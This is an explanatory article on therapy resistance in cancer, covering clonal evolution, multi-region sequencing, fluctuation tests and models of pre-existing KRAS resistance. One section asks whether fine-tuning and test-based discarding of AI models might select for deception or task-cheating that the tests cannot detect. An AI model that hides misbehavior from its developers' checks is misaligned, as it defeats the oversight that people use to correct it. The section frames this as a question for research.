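# Therapy resistance in cancer, and whether suppressing misbehavior in AI systems selects for failures that are harder to remove

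## How a tumor evolves and why treatment selects

Therapy resistance in cancer is the capacity of some tumor cells to survive and multiply under a treatment that kills the others. It is the main obstacle to curing cancers that have spread. A drug often shrinks such a cancer, sometimes until it no longer shows on scans, but months or years later the cancer grows back and the drug no longer works. Biologists explain this as evolution inside the patient. A tumor is a large population of varying cells, and a drug changes which of them leave descendants. Something similar may happen in AI, where developers train models to stop misbehaving, test them, and discard or replace the ones that fail. How similar the two are depends on the details of selection, which are best understood in tumors.

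### Copying errors

A human cell stores its genetic information in DNA, a long molecule that works like a text in four chemical letters. Before dividing, the cell copies all of its roughly six billion letters so that each daughter cell gets a full set. *Links between DNA Replication, Stem Cells and Cancer* (Vassilev and DePamphilis, 2017) reports that the copying enzymes insert roughly one wrong letter per 100,000, which amounts to some 60,000 errors per division. Proofreading and repair enzymes then correct nearly all of them, leaving between 0.3 and 3 per copy of the genome. Each remaining error is a mutation, a lasting change that the cell's descendants inherit. Ultraviolet light and tobacco smoke also cause mutations by damaging DNA directly, and *Contrasting somatic mutation patterns in aging human neurons and oligodendrocytes* used single-cell sequencing and found that mutations build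 up with age even in neurons, which do not divide.

The mutation rate per cell division is hard to measure in living tissue, because many divisions with few errors can produce the same number of mutations as a few divisions with many errors. Werner, Case and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring single cell divisions in human tissues from multi-region sequencing data*, addressed this problem by comparing several samples from one tissue. They reconstructed the samples' ancestral cells and counted the mutations separating one ancestor from another. Since divisions come in whole numbers, those counts tend to cluster at multiples of the rate per division. The method gave 1.14 mutations per division in early blood formation and 1.37 in the developing brain. In 131 biopsies from 16 tumors, the rate was 4 to 100 times higher, though the clustering was less clear than in healthy tissue.

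### From one cell to a population

The idea that a tumor descends from a single cell goes back to the biologist Theodor Boveri in the early twentieth century, according to the review *Cancer evolution*. Peter Nowell, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, extended it into a theory of the whole course of the disease. His paper *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976) begins with the evidence for a single founding cell. In many tumors, every cell has the same abnormal set of chromosomes. Tumors of plasma cells, the cells that make antibodies, almost always produce one uniform antibody. A third line of evidence comes from women who have inherited two distinguishable versions of an enzyme, one on each X chromosome. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of its two X chromosomes, so these women's healthy tissue is a mix of cells that make one version and cells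 that make the other, but all the cells of a given tumor typically make the same version.

A clone is a group of cells that descend from one cell and share its mutations, and a subclone is a later branch within it. In Nowell's model, the first change partly frees a normal cell from the controls on growth, and its descendants multiply. They are also genetically unstable, so they keep producing variants. Nearly all the variants die because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally one grows better than its neighbors, its descendants become the majority, and the process repeats.

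Nowell could watch this happen in one disease, chronic granulocytic leukemia, a blood cancer now called chronic myeloid leukemia. In 85 to 90 percent of typical cases, the cancer cells carry the same chromosome rearrangement, the Philadelphia chromosome, and the disease is fairly mild for several years. When it turns rapidly fatal, cells with additional chromosome changes have often become the majority. Nowell had only one examination of most tumors, and he conceded that a correlation between more abnormal chromosomes and more malignant behavior does not prove that one causes the other.

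Nowell explained resistance with the same model. A population that keeps generating variants will eventually produce some that a given treatment cannot kill, and the treatment then kills the cells competing with them. He suspected that chemotherapy and radiation might speed up the tumor's evolution, since both can cause mutations and both weaken the immune system. He used the word "mutant" loosely, for any heritable change in a cell's character, including changes in which genes are active, and he left open how much of resistance was genetic. He also depicted tumor growth mostly as one variant after another taking over, whereas researchers later sampled tumors and found some in which many branches coexist.

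### Three conditions for selection

Six years before Nowell's paper the geneticist Richard Lewontin had set out what any population needs in order to evolve in this way. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals differ from one another.
2. Differences in survival or reproduction: some kinds of individual leave more descendants than others in a given environment.
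3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

The population changes wherever all three conditions hold. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, and Lewontin mentions genes and culture as equally good carriers. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth and one divides faster, its share of the population will increase.

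One of his examples involves no living things. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory kept RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copying itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and then added a substance that slows the copying. With this inhibitor present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. After 41 minutes, the original would have multiplied about a thousandfold and the mutant about 1.5 millionfold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled in one minute, so the mutant was at no disadvantage. Whether resistance puts tumor cells at a disadvantage without treatment is an open question in each case, and some treatment strategies depend on the answer.

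Lewontin himself counted tumors as selection among cells and described radiation and chemotherapy as ways of lowering the fitness of the cells that divide. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) supports this classification. It examined nine candidate levels of selection and found that cells met all three conditions, while the evidence for several other levels, such as whole metastases, was incomplete. According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, the philosopher of biology Pierre-Luc Germain accepts that cells in a body meet the minimal requirements but does not regard them as a textbook Darwinian population. Many tumor cells also cannot keep dividing for long, and resistance in such a cell dies out with it, so only a resistant cell that can renew itself matters to the patient, as the Institute of Cancer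 Research's *Ways of escape* (2017) points out.

When a drug kills most of a tumor, some cells may survive because they carry a change that protects them. If their daughter cells inherit that change, the survivors will be more resistant on average than the cells that died, and so will the tumor that grows from them. But a cell may also survive only because it sat far from a blood vessel, where little of the drug arrived. Its descendants don't inherit that protection, so they are as sensitive as the original tumor, and the same drug should work again.

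A change that protects tumor cells from a drug can exist before the first dose (pre-existing resistance) or arise during treatment, partly because of it (therapy-induced resistance). *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) allows for both. It also describes competitive release, in which resistant cells grow faster once a drug has cleared away the sensitive cells that competed with them for space and nutrients. The evolutionary biologist Carlo Maley said in UCSF's *Evolution of Cancer Can Shed Light on Drug Resistance*, "There is no cancer therapy known that does not select for resistance." His claim holds only when some cancer cells survive treatment, and drugs do cure a few cancers even after they have spread.

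### How many cells

Doctors can usually detect a tumor once it measures about a cubic centimeter, which by convention means a billion cells (10⁹). McGraw Hill's *Gompertzian tumor growth* puts the lethal burden at about a trillion cells (10¹²), or one kilogram. Del Monte (2009), in *Does the cell number 10⁹ still really fit one gram of tumor*, argued that 100 million cells per cubic centimeter is more realistic for tumors of epithelial tissue, the linings and glands where 85 percent of human tumors arise.

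Most of a tumor's history happens before anyone sees it. Ten doublings turn one cell into about a thousand, and thirty make about a billion. *Tumor Cell Seeding During Surgery* gives the example of a slow breast tumor that doubles about every 120 days. It takes about six years to reach a million cells, when it is one millimeter across and still invisible to scans, and another three years to reach a billion.

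If a single changed letter of DNA is enough to defeat a drug, a tumor of detectable size has a fair chance of containing a resistant cell before treatment begins. Growing from one cell to a billion takes roughly a billion divisions, or more if many cells die on the way. The tumors that Werner and colleagues studied gained between about 3 and 53 mutations per billion letters of DNA at each division. At those rates, any given letter of the genome will have changed somewhere in the tumor between about 3 and 53 times by the time a doctor finds it. Del Monte's lower cell count gives a tenth of that figure. The estimate is crude because some of the altered cells will have died. The Institute of Cancer Research calls the chance of resistance a "numbers game" that depends on clone size and mutation rate, which is one reason small tumors are easier to treat.

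A treatment that kills 99.9 percent of a billion cells leaves a million. The tumor no longer shows on a scan, but ten doublings will restore it. Doctors call what remains minimal residual disease, meaning cancer cells at levels too low for scans or ordinary examination to detect. An invented case shows how repeated treatment changes the mix of sensitive and resistant cells. In this case, one cell in a million is fully resistant at the start, each round kills 99.9 percent of the sensitive cells, and no cells grow back between rounds.

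| | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| After round 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After round 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Over three rounds, the drug in this example has made the tumor about a million times smaller. Almost all the remaining cells are resistant, though the drug did not cause their resistance.

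### Treatments and trials

Chemotherapy kills dividing cells, usually by interfering with their DNA, so it also harms healthy dividing tissue. A targeted drug blocks a specific molecule that the cancer cells depend on. Imatinib, for example, blocks the abnormal protein that the Philadelphia chromosome produces. Hormone therapy deprives a tumor of a hormone that stimulates its growth, such as testosterone in prostate cancer or estrogen in many breast cancers.

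Trials of these treatments often report time to progression, the time from the start of treatment until the cancer measurably worsens, and usually summarize it as a median. A median of 12 months means that the cancer had worsened within 12 months in half of the patients. The median doesn't show how the other half fared, so two drugs can have the same median even if one cures a fifth of the patients and the other cures nobody.

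A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups, counting at each moment only patients who have not yet had the event. If the hazard ratio for progression is 0.5, patients on the new treatment are progressing at half the rate of the comparison group. This doubles the median time to progression if the rates stay constant, but they rarely do, and the ratio is a kind of average over the trial. Researchers normally add a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a result of 0.6 with an interval from 0.3 to 1.2 leaves open whether the treatment helped.

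A randomized comparison assigns patients to treatments by chance, so differences in age, general health or the extent of the disease tend to even out between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure. Without randomization, a new treatment can look good because doctors gave it to fitter patients, or because the earlier patients used for comparison had worse care overall. Even with randomization, a trial of twenty or thirty people can end up with lopsided groups by chance.

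### The question for AI

The AI models behind today's chat assistants are programs whose behavior depends on their parameters, which are often many billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running the model on an example, scoring the output, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks, and developers use it partly to suppress misbehavior such as deceiving users or cheating on a task. If the analogy with cancer holds, suppression might remove the misbehavior that is easy to find and leave whatever the tests and the training cannot reach. But an ordinary training run adjusts a single set of parameters rather than choosing among competing models, so it is far from obvious that "selection" is the right word.

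A population might exist at other levels. Developers may carry out several training runs and keep the model that passes their tests, making each run a variant. A successor model can take over training data, methods or even parameters from its predecessor, which would be a form of inheritance. Running agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task with their own instructions and memory, could also form a population, since operators can copy the agents that do well and shut down the rest. Lewontin's conditions do not require a particular mechanism, so they do not rule out any of these on that basis. They do require first defining the individuals, what they inherit and what counts as their success, a point *Natural Selection beyond Life* stresses for uses outside biology. A developer who discards every model that fails a test deliberately creates differences in survival. Experiments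 would have to show whether the models differ in how they misbehave and whether those differences pass to the next model or agent.

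## Lung and kidney tumors sampled in many places

Once DNA sequencing became cheap enough, researchers could compare the genes in several pieces of the same tumor, a method called multi-region sequencing. In many kidney and lung cancers, the pieces share fewer of their mutations than they would if one variant after another had taken over the whole tumor, as Nowell mostly depicted it.

### Four kidney tumors

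In *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing* (2012), Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues studied four patients whose kidney cancer had spread. All four were in a trial of everolimus, a drug that blocks the growth-signaling protein mTOR, and surgeons removed the diseased kidney after about six weeks of treatment. From the first patient, the team sequenced biopsies taken before treatment, seven usable regions of the kidney tumor, and pieces of metastases, the tumors that grow from cells that have spread. They sequenced only the exome, the one or two percent of the genome that codes for proteins.

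The team counted 128 mutations in the first patient's cancer. Forty appeared in every region, 59 in several regions and 29 in only one. A single sample contained, on average, about 70 of the 128 mutations, or 55 percent. In the second patient, too, only 31 percent of the mutations appeared in every region when the team included a liver metastasis.

Such differences could appear if the sequencing had missed mutations in some regions. The team therefore resequenced two regions at more than three times the depth and found that the first round had missed only 2 of 141 mutations. The drug had not created the variety either, since 67 of the 71 mutations in the kidney biopsy from before treatment were still there afterwards, and the main branches of the family tree existed before the first dose.

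In the first patient, the gene SETD2 had three different mutations. The metastases shared one, a single region of the kidney tumor had another, and the remaining regions had a third. All of these cells had already lost their other copy of the gene, so three lineages had independently acquired a mutation in their only remaining copy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, which suggests that losing SETD2 helps these cells grow.

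Driver mutations help a cancer grow, while passenger mutations do not. Among the known drivers of this kidney cancer, only VHL was mutated in every region. *Dissecting cancer evolution at the macro-heterogeneity and micro-heterogeneity scale* describes the same pattern in ten kidney tumors. All ten had lost VHL early, but on average more than two thirds of the driver changes differed between regions. Other kidney cancers vary less. In four patients with the papillary type, *Recurrent chromosomal gains and heterogeneous driver mutations characterise papillary renal cancer evolution* found that an average of 20.6 percent of mutations were missing from at least one region (range 5 to 49 percent).

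### Building a family tree

Researchers reconstruct a tumor's history from which samples share which mutations. The simplest method assumes that each mutation arises only once and that descendants never lose it. In this invented example, a surgeon takes three samples from one tumor:

| Mutation | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
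| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes |

All three samples carry mutations 1 and 2, so these arose in a common ancestor and form the trunk of the tree. Their order remains unknown, because no sample has one without the other. A and B also share mutation 3, so they have a common ancestor that C lacks. Mutations 4, 5 and 6 each arose on a branch that leads to a single sample:

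- Trunk: mutations 1 and 2
  - Branch with mutation 3
    - Sample A: mutation 4
    - Sample B: mutation 5
  - Sample C: mutation 6

Suppose the laboratory then finds mutation 7 in B and C but not in A. Mutation 3 groups B with A, but mutation 7 groups it with C, and no single branching order allows both. Sample B may be a mixture of two subclones, one related to A and the other to C. The share of cells carrying each mutation helps to check this. If 60 percent of the cells in B carry mutation 3 and 30 percent carry mutation 7, the mutations could be in separate subclones. If the figures are 70 and 60 percent, at least 30 percent of the cells must carry both, and one of the method's assumptions has failed.

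Gerlinger and colleagues found this in the first patient. One region of the kidney tumor shared some mutations with the metastases and others with the rest of the tumor. The mutations shared with the metastases were more frequent than the others, which supported the idea that the region contained two subclones.

### One hundred lung tumors

TRACERx is a British study that aims to follow 842 people with early non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, from surgery until cure or relapse. *Tracking the evolution of non-small-cell lung cancer* (Jamal-Hanjani, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) covers the first 100 patients. The researchers sequenced 327 regions, typically three per tumor, and no patient had received drug treatment for the cancer before surgery.

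The team looked at mutations, which are small changes in the DNA sequence, and at copy-number changes, which are gains or losses of whole stretches of chromosome. They called a change clonal if all the cancer cells had it and subclonal if only some did. In the median tumor, 30 percent of the mutations and 48 percent of the copy-number changes were subclonal. The share of mutations that were subclonal ranged from 0.5 to 93 percent across tumors. Tobacco smoke had caused large numbers of clonal mutations in many of these tumors, which lowers the subclonal percentage.

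Copy-number changes also complicate the trees. When a cell loses a piece of chromosome, it loses the mutations on that piece, and a trunk mutation lost this way looks like a branch mutation. The team estimated that such losses accounted for a median of 13 percent of the subclonal mutations.

### Why one biopsy misleads

A doctor who takes only sample A in the invented example will find mutations 1 to 4 in every cell. The doctor can't tell from that sample that 3 and 4 belong to a branch, and will miss mutations 5 and 6. TRACERx researchers use the term "illusion of clonality" for mistaking a branch mutation for one shared by the whole tumor. Jamal-Hanjani and colleagues calculated that 76 percent of subclonal mutations could have looked clonal if each tumor had been sampled in only one place.

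The error matters when a doctor chooses a targeted drug, because a drug against mutation 4 would leave the cells in B and C unharmed. Of the 100 lung tumors, 86 had a change that drug trials were testing as a target, and in 17 of these at least one such change was subclonal. Twelve of the 17 also had a clonal target, which would be the better choice. Mutations in the genes EGFR, MET and BRAF were almost always on the trunk. The team thinks this is why tumors at several sites in the body often shrink together when a drug targets one of these mutations.

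Tests of gene activity can mislead in the same way. Gerlinger's team applied a test that sorts kidney cancers into good and poor prognosis. In the first patient, it classified some regions of the tumor as good prognosis and others as poor, and it classified the metastases as good.

*The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* (Frankell, Dietzen et al., 2023) extended the lung study to 421 patients and 1,644 regions. In three patients, a mass that pathologists had diagnosed as a single tumor was two or three unrelated tumors that had grown together. In each mass, some but not all of the tumors had a KRAS mutation that drugs can target.

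### Diversity and relapse

A main aim of TRACERx was to test whether patients with more varied tumors do worse. The hazard ratios below are for relapse or death after surgery and compare patients above and below the median on each measure, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | First 100 patients | First 421 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutations that are subclonal | 0.86 (0.40–1.85) | 0.85 (0.64–1.13) |
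| Share of copy-number changes that are subclonal | 4.9 (1.8–13.1) | 1.38 (1.03–1.83) |
| Size of recent subclonal expansions | not reported | 1.70 (1.27–2.28) |

Diversity of copy-number changes predicted outcomes in both analyses, but diversity of mutations did not in either. The estimated effect of copy-number diversity fell from a nearly fivefold increase in risk to a 38 percent increase. The first estimate came from few patients and was very uncertain. Median follow-up also rose from 554 to 1,702 days, and Frankell and colleagues found that copy-number diversity was associated mainly with relapses in the first year, which make up most of the relapses in a short study.

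The third measure, recent expansion, is how far a subclone at the tip of a branch has spread within the sampled regions. When the team combined the measures with tumor stage, age, smoking and other factors, recent expansion still predicted relapse or death in these patients, but copy-number diversity no longer did.

### Selection or drift

A mutation can become common through selection or by chance (neutral drift). In a growing tumor, even a mutation that gives cells no advantage ends up in many of them if it arose early enough. Finding many subclones therefore does not show that they differ in fitness.

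In 2016, Williams, Sottoriva, Graham and colleagues turned this observation into a test. The simplest version assumes that all tumor cells divide at the same rate and none die. A mutation that arises when the tumor has N cells starts in one cell out of N, and because the cells carrying it grow as fast as the others, it keeps that share, f = 1/N. Growth from one cell to N cells takes N − 1 divisions, and each division adds the same number of mutations on average. The number of mutations present in at least a share f of the cells, M(f), should therefore rise in proportion to 1/f. For example, about twice as many mutations should appear in at least 1 percent of the cells as in at least 2 percent. A fitter subclone disturbs this pattern because all the mutations of its founding cell, including those that don't help it grow, rise to a high share together.

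Sud and Houlston (2026) review the results and the objections in *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*. Williams and colleagues applied the test to 904 tumors of 14 types and classified about 32 percent as neutral. They classified a tumor as neutral if its R², a measure of how closely the data follow the predicted straight line, was at least 0.98 out of a possible 1. In a later study of an eye cancer, *Punctuated evolution of canonical genomic aberrations in uveal melanoma*, all 12 tumors tested passed the test.

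Critics replied that tumors under selection can also pass the neutrality test. Tarabichi and colleagues simulated tumors with two to four subclones whose fitness advantage was about 1 to 5 percent, and obtained R² values between 0.90 and 0.99. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues corrected the data for copy-number changes, which distort a mutation's apparent frequency, far fewer tumors counted as neutral. Much of the original data came from sequencing that read each position only 30 to 60 times, which can blur the bump that a fitter subclone makes in the curve. Errors also occur in the other direction, because extra copies of a chromosome segment can make a harmless mutation look like a sign of a successful subclone.

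*Tumour heterogeneity and evolutionary dynamics in colorectal cancer* summarizes a different problem, raised by Bozic and colleagues. A new driver mutation is in too few cells for sequencing to detect, and one that has spread through the tumor is in nearly all of them, so sequencing is unlikely to find a driver at a frequency in between. The test uses mutations present in roughly a quarter to a half of the cells, which by its own simplified arithmetic arose when the tumor had between two and about four cells. A fitter subclone that arose later and is still small does not show up in that range.

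Frankell and colleagues also looked for selection by comparing mutations that change a protein with silent mutations, which alter the DNA but leave the protein the same. Silent mutations occur at roughly the rate expected from chance alone. The ratio of the two rates, dN/dS, is about 1 if protein changes make no difference and above 1 if selection favors them. In lung adenocarcinoma, one of the two main types in the study, the ratio for subclonal mutations was significantly above 1 in 22 of 40 common cancer genes. Across lung cancer genes, the ratio was 2.09 for subclonal mutations that had taken over at least one sampled region and 1.33 for other subclonal mutations. In squamous-cell carcinoma, the other main type, 11 of 31 genes showed subclonal selection, but the ratio for all the cancer genes combined did not show it.

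Estimates of how strong that selection is depend on the model used. *Agent‐Based Simulations of Lung Tumor Evolution* (Coggan, Black and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulations with the TRACERx data. In the first, a cell's chances depended only on its own mutations. In the second, cells competed with their neighbors for survival while the tumor expanded. Neither produced enough regional takeovers to match the data. In the third, the tumor stopped growing at a fixed size, but fitter groups of cells kept invading their neighbors' territory. This simulation did produce enough takeovers, provided selection was strong. However, limited computing power restricted its tumors to five million cells, and it implied much stronger selection in the real tumors than the first two simulations did.

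By 2026 the dispute had moved away from sorting tumors into neutral and selected ones. Sud and Houlston place them on a continuum, and *Clonal evolution in gastrointestinal cancers* likewise allows for nearly neutral growth in one period and strong selection in another. The lung data make pure drift hard to defend, at least for adenocarcinoma, though most individual mutations could still be passengers. It is still unknown how many tumors of other types grow almost neutrally before treatment, because a good fit to the 1/f curve does not prove that a tumor grew neutrally.

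### What diversity predicts about resistance

The TRACERx hazard ratios measure relapse after surgery, which can happen because cells left the lung before the operation, whether or not those cells could survive a drug. For drug treatment, Mubin, Alnukhali and colleagues (2026) report in *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance* that more branching is associated with worse outcomes, but that genetic complexity alone does not consistently predict how a tumor responds.

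One reason is that sequencing detects large subclones, while resistance can start from a tiny one. A subclone that makes up a thousandth of a billion-cell tumor has a million cells. A mutation on one of the two gene copies in those cells would appear in about 1 in every 2,000 reads. The larger TRACERx analysis read each position about 413 times, so it would almost always miss the mutation. Finding out whether a particular resistance mutation was there before treatment therefore takes a more sensitive search.

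A tumor that looks neutral can also contain resistant cells. Neutrality means that a mutation makes no difference under present conditions, and a drug changes those conditions. The resistant RNA in Spiegelman's test tube had no advantage until he added the inhibitor. Sud and Houlston therefore warn against assuming that a "neutral" tumor is unlikely to become resistant.

Treatment may even make a tumor look more neutral. Persi, Sudalagunta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-level selection in tumors as a universal marker of resistance to therapy*, calculated dN/dS across all sequenced genes in five groups of patients whose cancers had become resistant. The ratio tended to be closer to 1 after treatment than before, although the evidence was weak in the bladder cancer group. Among 89 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, those whose ratio was near 1 or moving toward it died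 sooner. A group of melanoma patients showed no shift toward 1. Because the measure compares samples from before and after treatment, it might help doctors monitor a patient, but they cannot use it to predict which drug will fail.

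## Colorectal cancer and the origin of resistant cells

Researchers have used colorectal cancer, which is cancer of the colon or rectum, to study whether resistance is pre-existing or therapy-induced.

Many colorectal cancers depend on EGFR, a cell-surface receptor that receives growth signals. The antibodies cetuximab and panitumumab attach to the outer part of the receptor and block it. Inside the cell, a protein called KRAS helps pass the signal on. Some mutations keep KRAS active, so the cell keeps growing even when an antibody blocks the receptor. Doctors therefore give these antibodies to patients whose tumors appear to have normal KRAS. Even when the treatment works at first, resistance typically appears within 12 months, according to *Anti-EGFR Therapy in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*. *Unveiling acquired resistance to anti-EGFR therapies in colorectal cancer* describes two main ways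 the cells escape. Some restart the growth signal inside the cell, often through a mutation in KRAS or its relative NRAS. Others change the outer part of EGFR so that the antibody no longer attaches.

### The fluctuation test

Bacteriologists faced the same question decades earlier. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. Researchers disagreed about whether contact with the virus made a few bacteria immune or whether a few had already mutated and the virus merely killed the rest. Testing the survivors' offspring could not show which explanation was right, because the offspring would be resistant either way.

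Luria and Delbruck (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found an indirect method, now known as the fluctuation test:

1. Start many separate cultures from 50 to 500 bacteria each, few enough that a resistant one is very unlikely to be among them.
2. Let the cultures grow without the virus until they reach their maximum density.
3. Spread each culture, or a measured sample of it, on a plate covered with virus.
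4. Count the colonies that grow. Each colony comes from one resistant bacterium.
5. Compare the variance of the counts, which is the average squared distance from the mean, with the mean itself.

If contact with the virus creates the immunity, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming immune, whether or not its relatives do. The number of immune bacteria then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events and has a variance equal to its mean.

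If the bacteria mutate while the culture is growing, the count depends heavily on when they do so. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutation ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures will have few resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture with an early mutation will have a huge number. Luria and Delbruck compared this to a slot machine that usually pays little and rarely pays the jackpot. These invented counts have the same mean but very different variances:

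| Origin of resistance | Resistant colonies in five cultures | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On contact with the virus | 6, 13, 10, 14, 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Mutation during growth | 0, 1, 0, 47, 2 | 10 | 343 |

The real results looked like the second row. To check the method, Luria and Delbruck took ten samples from a single culture and found a mean of 16.7 colonies and a variance of 15, so the plating added no unusual variation. Samples from nine separate cultures had a mean of 26.8 and a variance of 1,217. In an experiment with 87 cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. Four of these cultures contained more than 200 resistant bacteria and 29 contained none. If resistance arose on contact, the chance of finding none in a given culture would be e^−28.6, or less than one in a trillion.

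The share of empty cultures also gives the mutation rate. If cultures undergo an average of m mutations each, a share e^−m of them will have none. Here that share was 29 out of 87, so m was 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so the rate was roughly three mutations per billion bacteria in each division cycle.

Luria and Delbruck considered this proof for their own bacteria and virus, but left open whether it held generally. They suspected a more complicated mechanism when the resistant culture appeared only several days after the sensitive bacteria had died.

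They also considered a more direct test, checking whether resistant bacteria tend to be close relatives, but it was impractical at the time. DNA barcoding now makes a similar test possible in cancer cells. Researchers insert a different short DNA sequence into each cell, let the cells multiply, divide the descendants among several dishes and add the drug to all of them. If certain lineages were resistant beforehand, the same barcodes should survive across the dishes. If cells become resistant at random during treatment, the surviving barcodes should differ from dish to dish. However, matching barcodes show only that some lineages had an inherited advantage, which could be full resistance or just a greater tendency to become resistant once exposed to the drug.

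### KRAS mutations in tumors and blood

Misale, Yaeger and colleagues (2012), in *Emergence of KRAS mutations and acquired resistance to anti EGFR therapy*, examined tumor samples from ten patients whose colorectal cancer had stopped responding to cetuximab or panitumumab. Six had KRAS mutations, and a seventh had extra copies of the normal KRAS gene. The team had enough tumor tissue from before treatment to run a sensitive test for six patients, and found no detectable KRAS mutations. Tumors from eight patients who had received chemotherapy but no EGFR antibody also had no detectable KRAS mutations. To check that KRAS was the cause, the team inserted the mutations into drug-sensitive cells in the laboratory, and the cells became resistant.

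The mutations also showed up in tumor DNA circulating in the blood. In one patient they were detectable ten months before scans showed that the cancer was growing again.

The same year, another team tested the blood of 28 patients who received panitumumab alone. Of the 24 whose tumors had seemed free of KRAS mutations, nine (38 percent) developed detectable ones, and three of the nine had several different ones. The mutations generally appeared in the blood five to six months after treatment began. Using a mathematical model, the team inferred from this timing that the mutant cells had formed small subclones before the first dose.

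These patients' data alone cannot settle the question, because a blood test can miss a small subclone. Researchers can look more closely at cell lines, which are cancer cells kept growing in laboratory dishes. Misale and colleagues made two sensitive cell lines resistant by growing them in cetuximab for months, then searched the original cells for the same changes. In one line, about one cell in 40,000 already had many extra copies of KRAS. In the other, about 0.2 percent of the cells already carried one of the two KRAS mutations that later appeared, but the team could not find the other mutation even after reading its position in the DNA more than 50,000 times.

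The team then grew a new population from a single cell with normal KRAS and exposed it to rising doses of cetuximab. A KRAS mutation appeared, which must have arisen after the population was founded. The drug need not have caused it, because an ordinary copying error could have produced the mutation and the drug could then have selected for it. The same cells grown without cetuximab showed no KRAS mutation, but this doesn't show that the drug caused it, because without the drug a new mutant would have stayed too rare to detect.

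Different resistance mutations may have different origins. *Acquired RAS or EGFR mutations and duration of response to EGFR blockade* reports small subclones with mutations in RAS genes, the family that includes KRAS and NRAS, in tumor samples from before treatment, but no mutations in the outer part of EGFR. Those EGFR mutations appeared later in the blood, mostly in patients whose tumors had shrunk more and stayed under control longer. They may arise during treatment, or they may already be present beforehand in fewer cells than the RAS mutations.

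The review *Metastatic Odyssey* argues that most "acquired" resistance comes from subclones that existed before treatment. Part of its evidence is that very sensitive sequencing has found low levels of resistance mutations in samples taken before treatment. Resistant clones can also go from undetectable to dominant within weeks, which the review cites as a sign of strong selection rather than mutation caused by treatment. The early detections are the better evidence. Rapid growth shows that the drug favors a mutant, but a mutant that arose during treatment would also grow rapidly.

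KRAS mutations probably don't explain all of the resistance either. In the resistant tumors that Misale and colleagues tested, mutant copies made up only 0.4 to 17 percent of the KRAS genes. Some of the normal copies came from healthy cells in the samples, but many tumor cells may have lacked the mutation too. Another analysis of patients on panitumumab found that tumors grew at the same rate whether or not mutant KRAS was present in the blood, which suggests that cells with normal KRAS were also resistant to the antibody.

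### How many resistant cells to expect

A model by Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, predicts how many resistant cells a tumor contains before treatment. The tumor starts from one sensitive cell. Its cells divide at rate b and die at rate d, and any one cell's line of descendants has a probability s = 1 − d/b of never dying out. There are n different single-letter changes in the DNA that can defeat the drug, and each occurs with probability u per division. When the tumor reaches M cells, the expected number of resistant cells, X, is approximately

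X ≈ M × n × (u/s) × ln(Ms)

Reaching M cells takes about M/s divisions, since many of the new cells die. Multiplying this by n × u gives the number of times a sensitive cell produces a resistant one. The logarithm accounts for the later growth of those resistant cells. Early mutations are rarer than late ones, but the resistant cells they produce have more time to multiply. Luria and Delbruck had shown that these effects cancel out, so the mutations in each generation contribute the same number of resistant cells on average. The total therefore rises with the number of generations, which is proportional to the logarithm of the tumor's size.

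In 2014, Bozic and Nowak, in *Timing and heterogeneity of mutations associated with drug resistance in metastatic cancers*, took values for colorectal cancer from the blood samples of the panitumumab patients. Cells divide 0.25 times per day and die at a rate of 0.181 per day, and 42 possible mutations each occur once per billion divisions. For a metastasis of a billion cells, the calculation is:

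- s = 1 − 0.181/0.25 = 0.276
- New resistant cells produced: 10⁹ × 42 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.276 ≈ 152
- ln(Ms) = ln(276,000,000) ≈ 19.4
- X ≈ 152 × 19.4 ≈ 2,960

So on average, about three cells in a million are resistant before the patient receives any drug. Most metastases of this size have fewer, because a few with unusually many resistant cells raise the average. The oldest surviving resistant clone has 2,237 cells on average, but its median size is 152.

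About 42 of the 152 new resistant cells start a clone that survives, so the chance that a metastasis of this size has no surviving resistant clone is e^−42, or practically zero. With a million cells instead of a billion, the expected number of surviving clones is 0.042, and about 96 percent of such metastases would have none.

The formula assumes that resistant cells grow as fast as sensitive ones before treatment. If resistance slows their growth, there will be fewer resistant cells, but Bozic and Nowak found that even cells with a tenth of the normal net growth rate would leave about six surviving clones.

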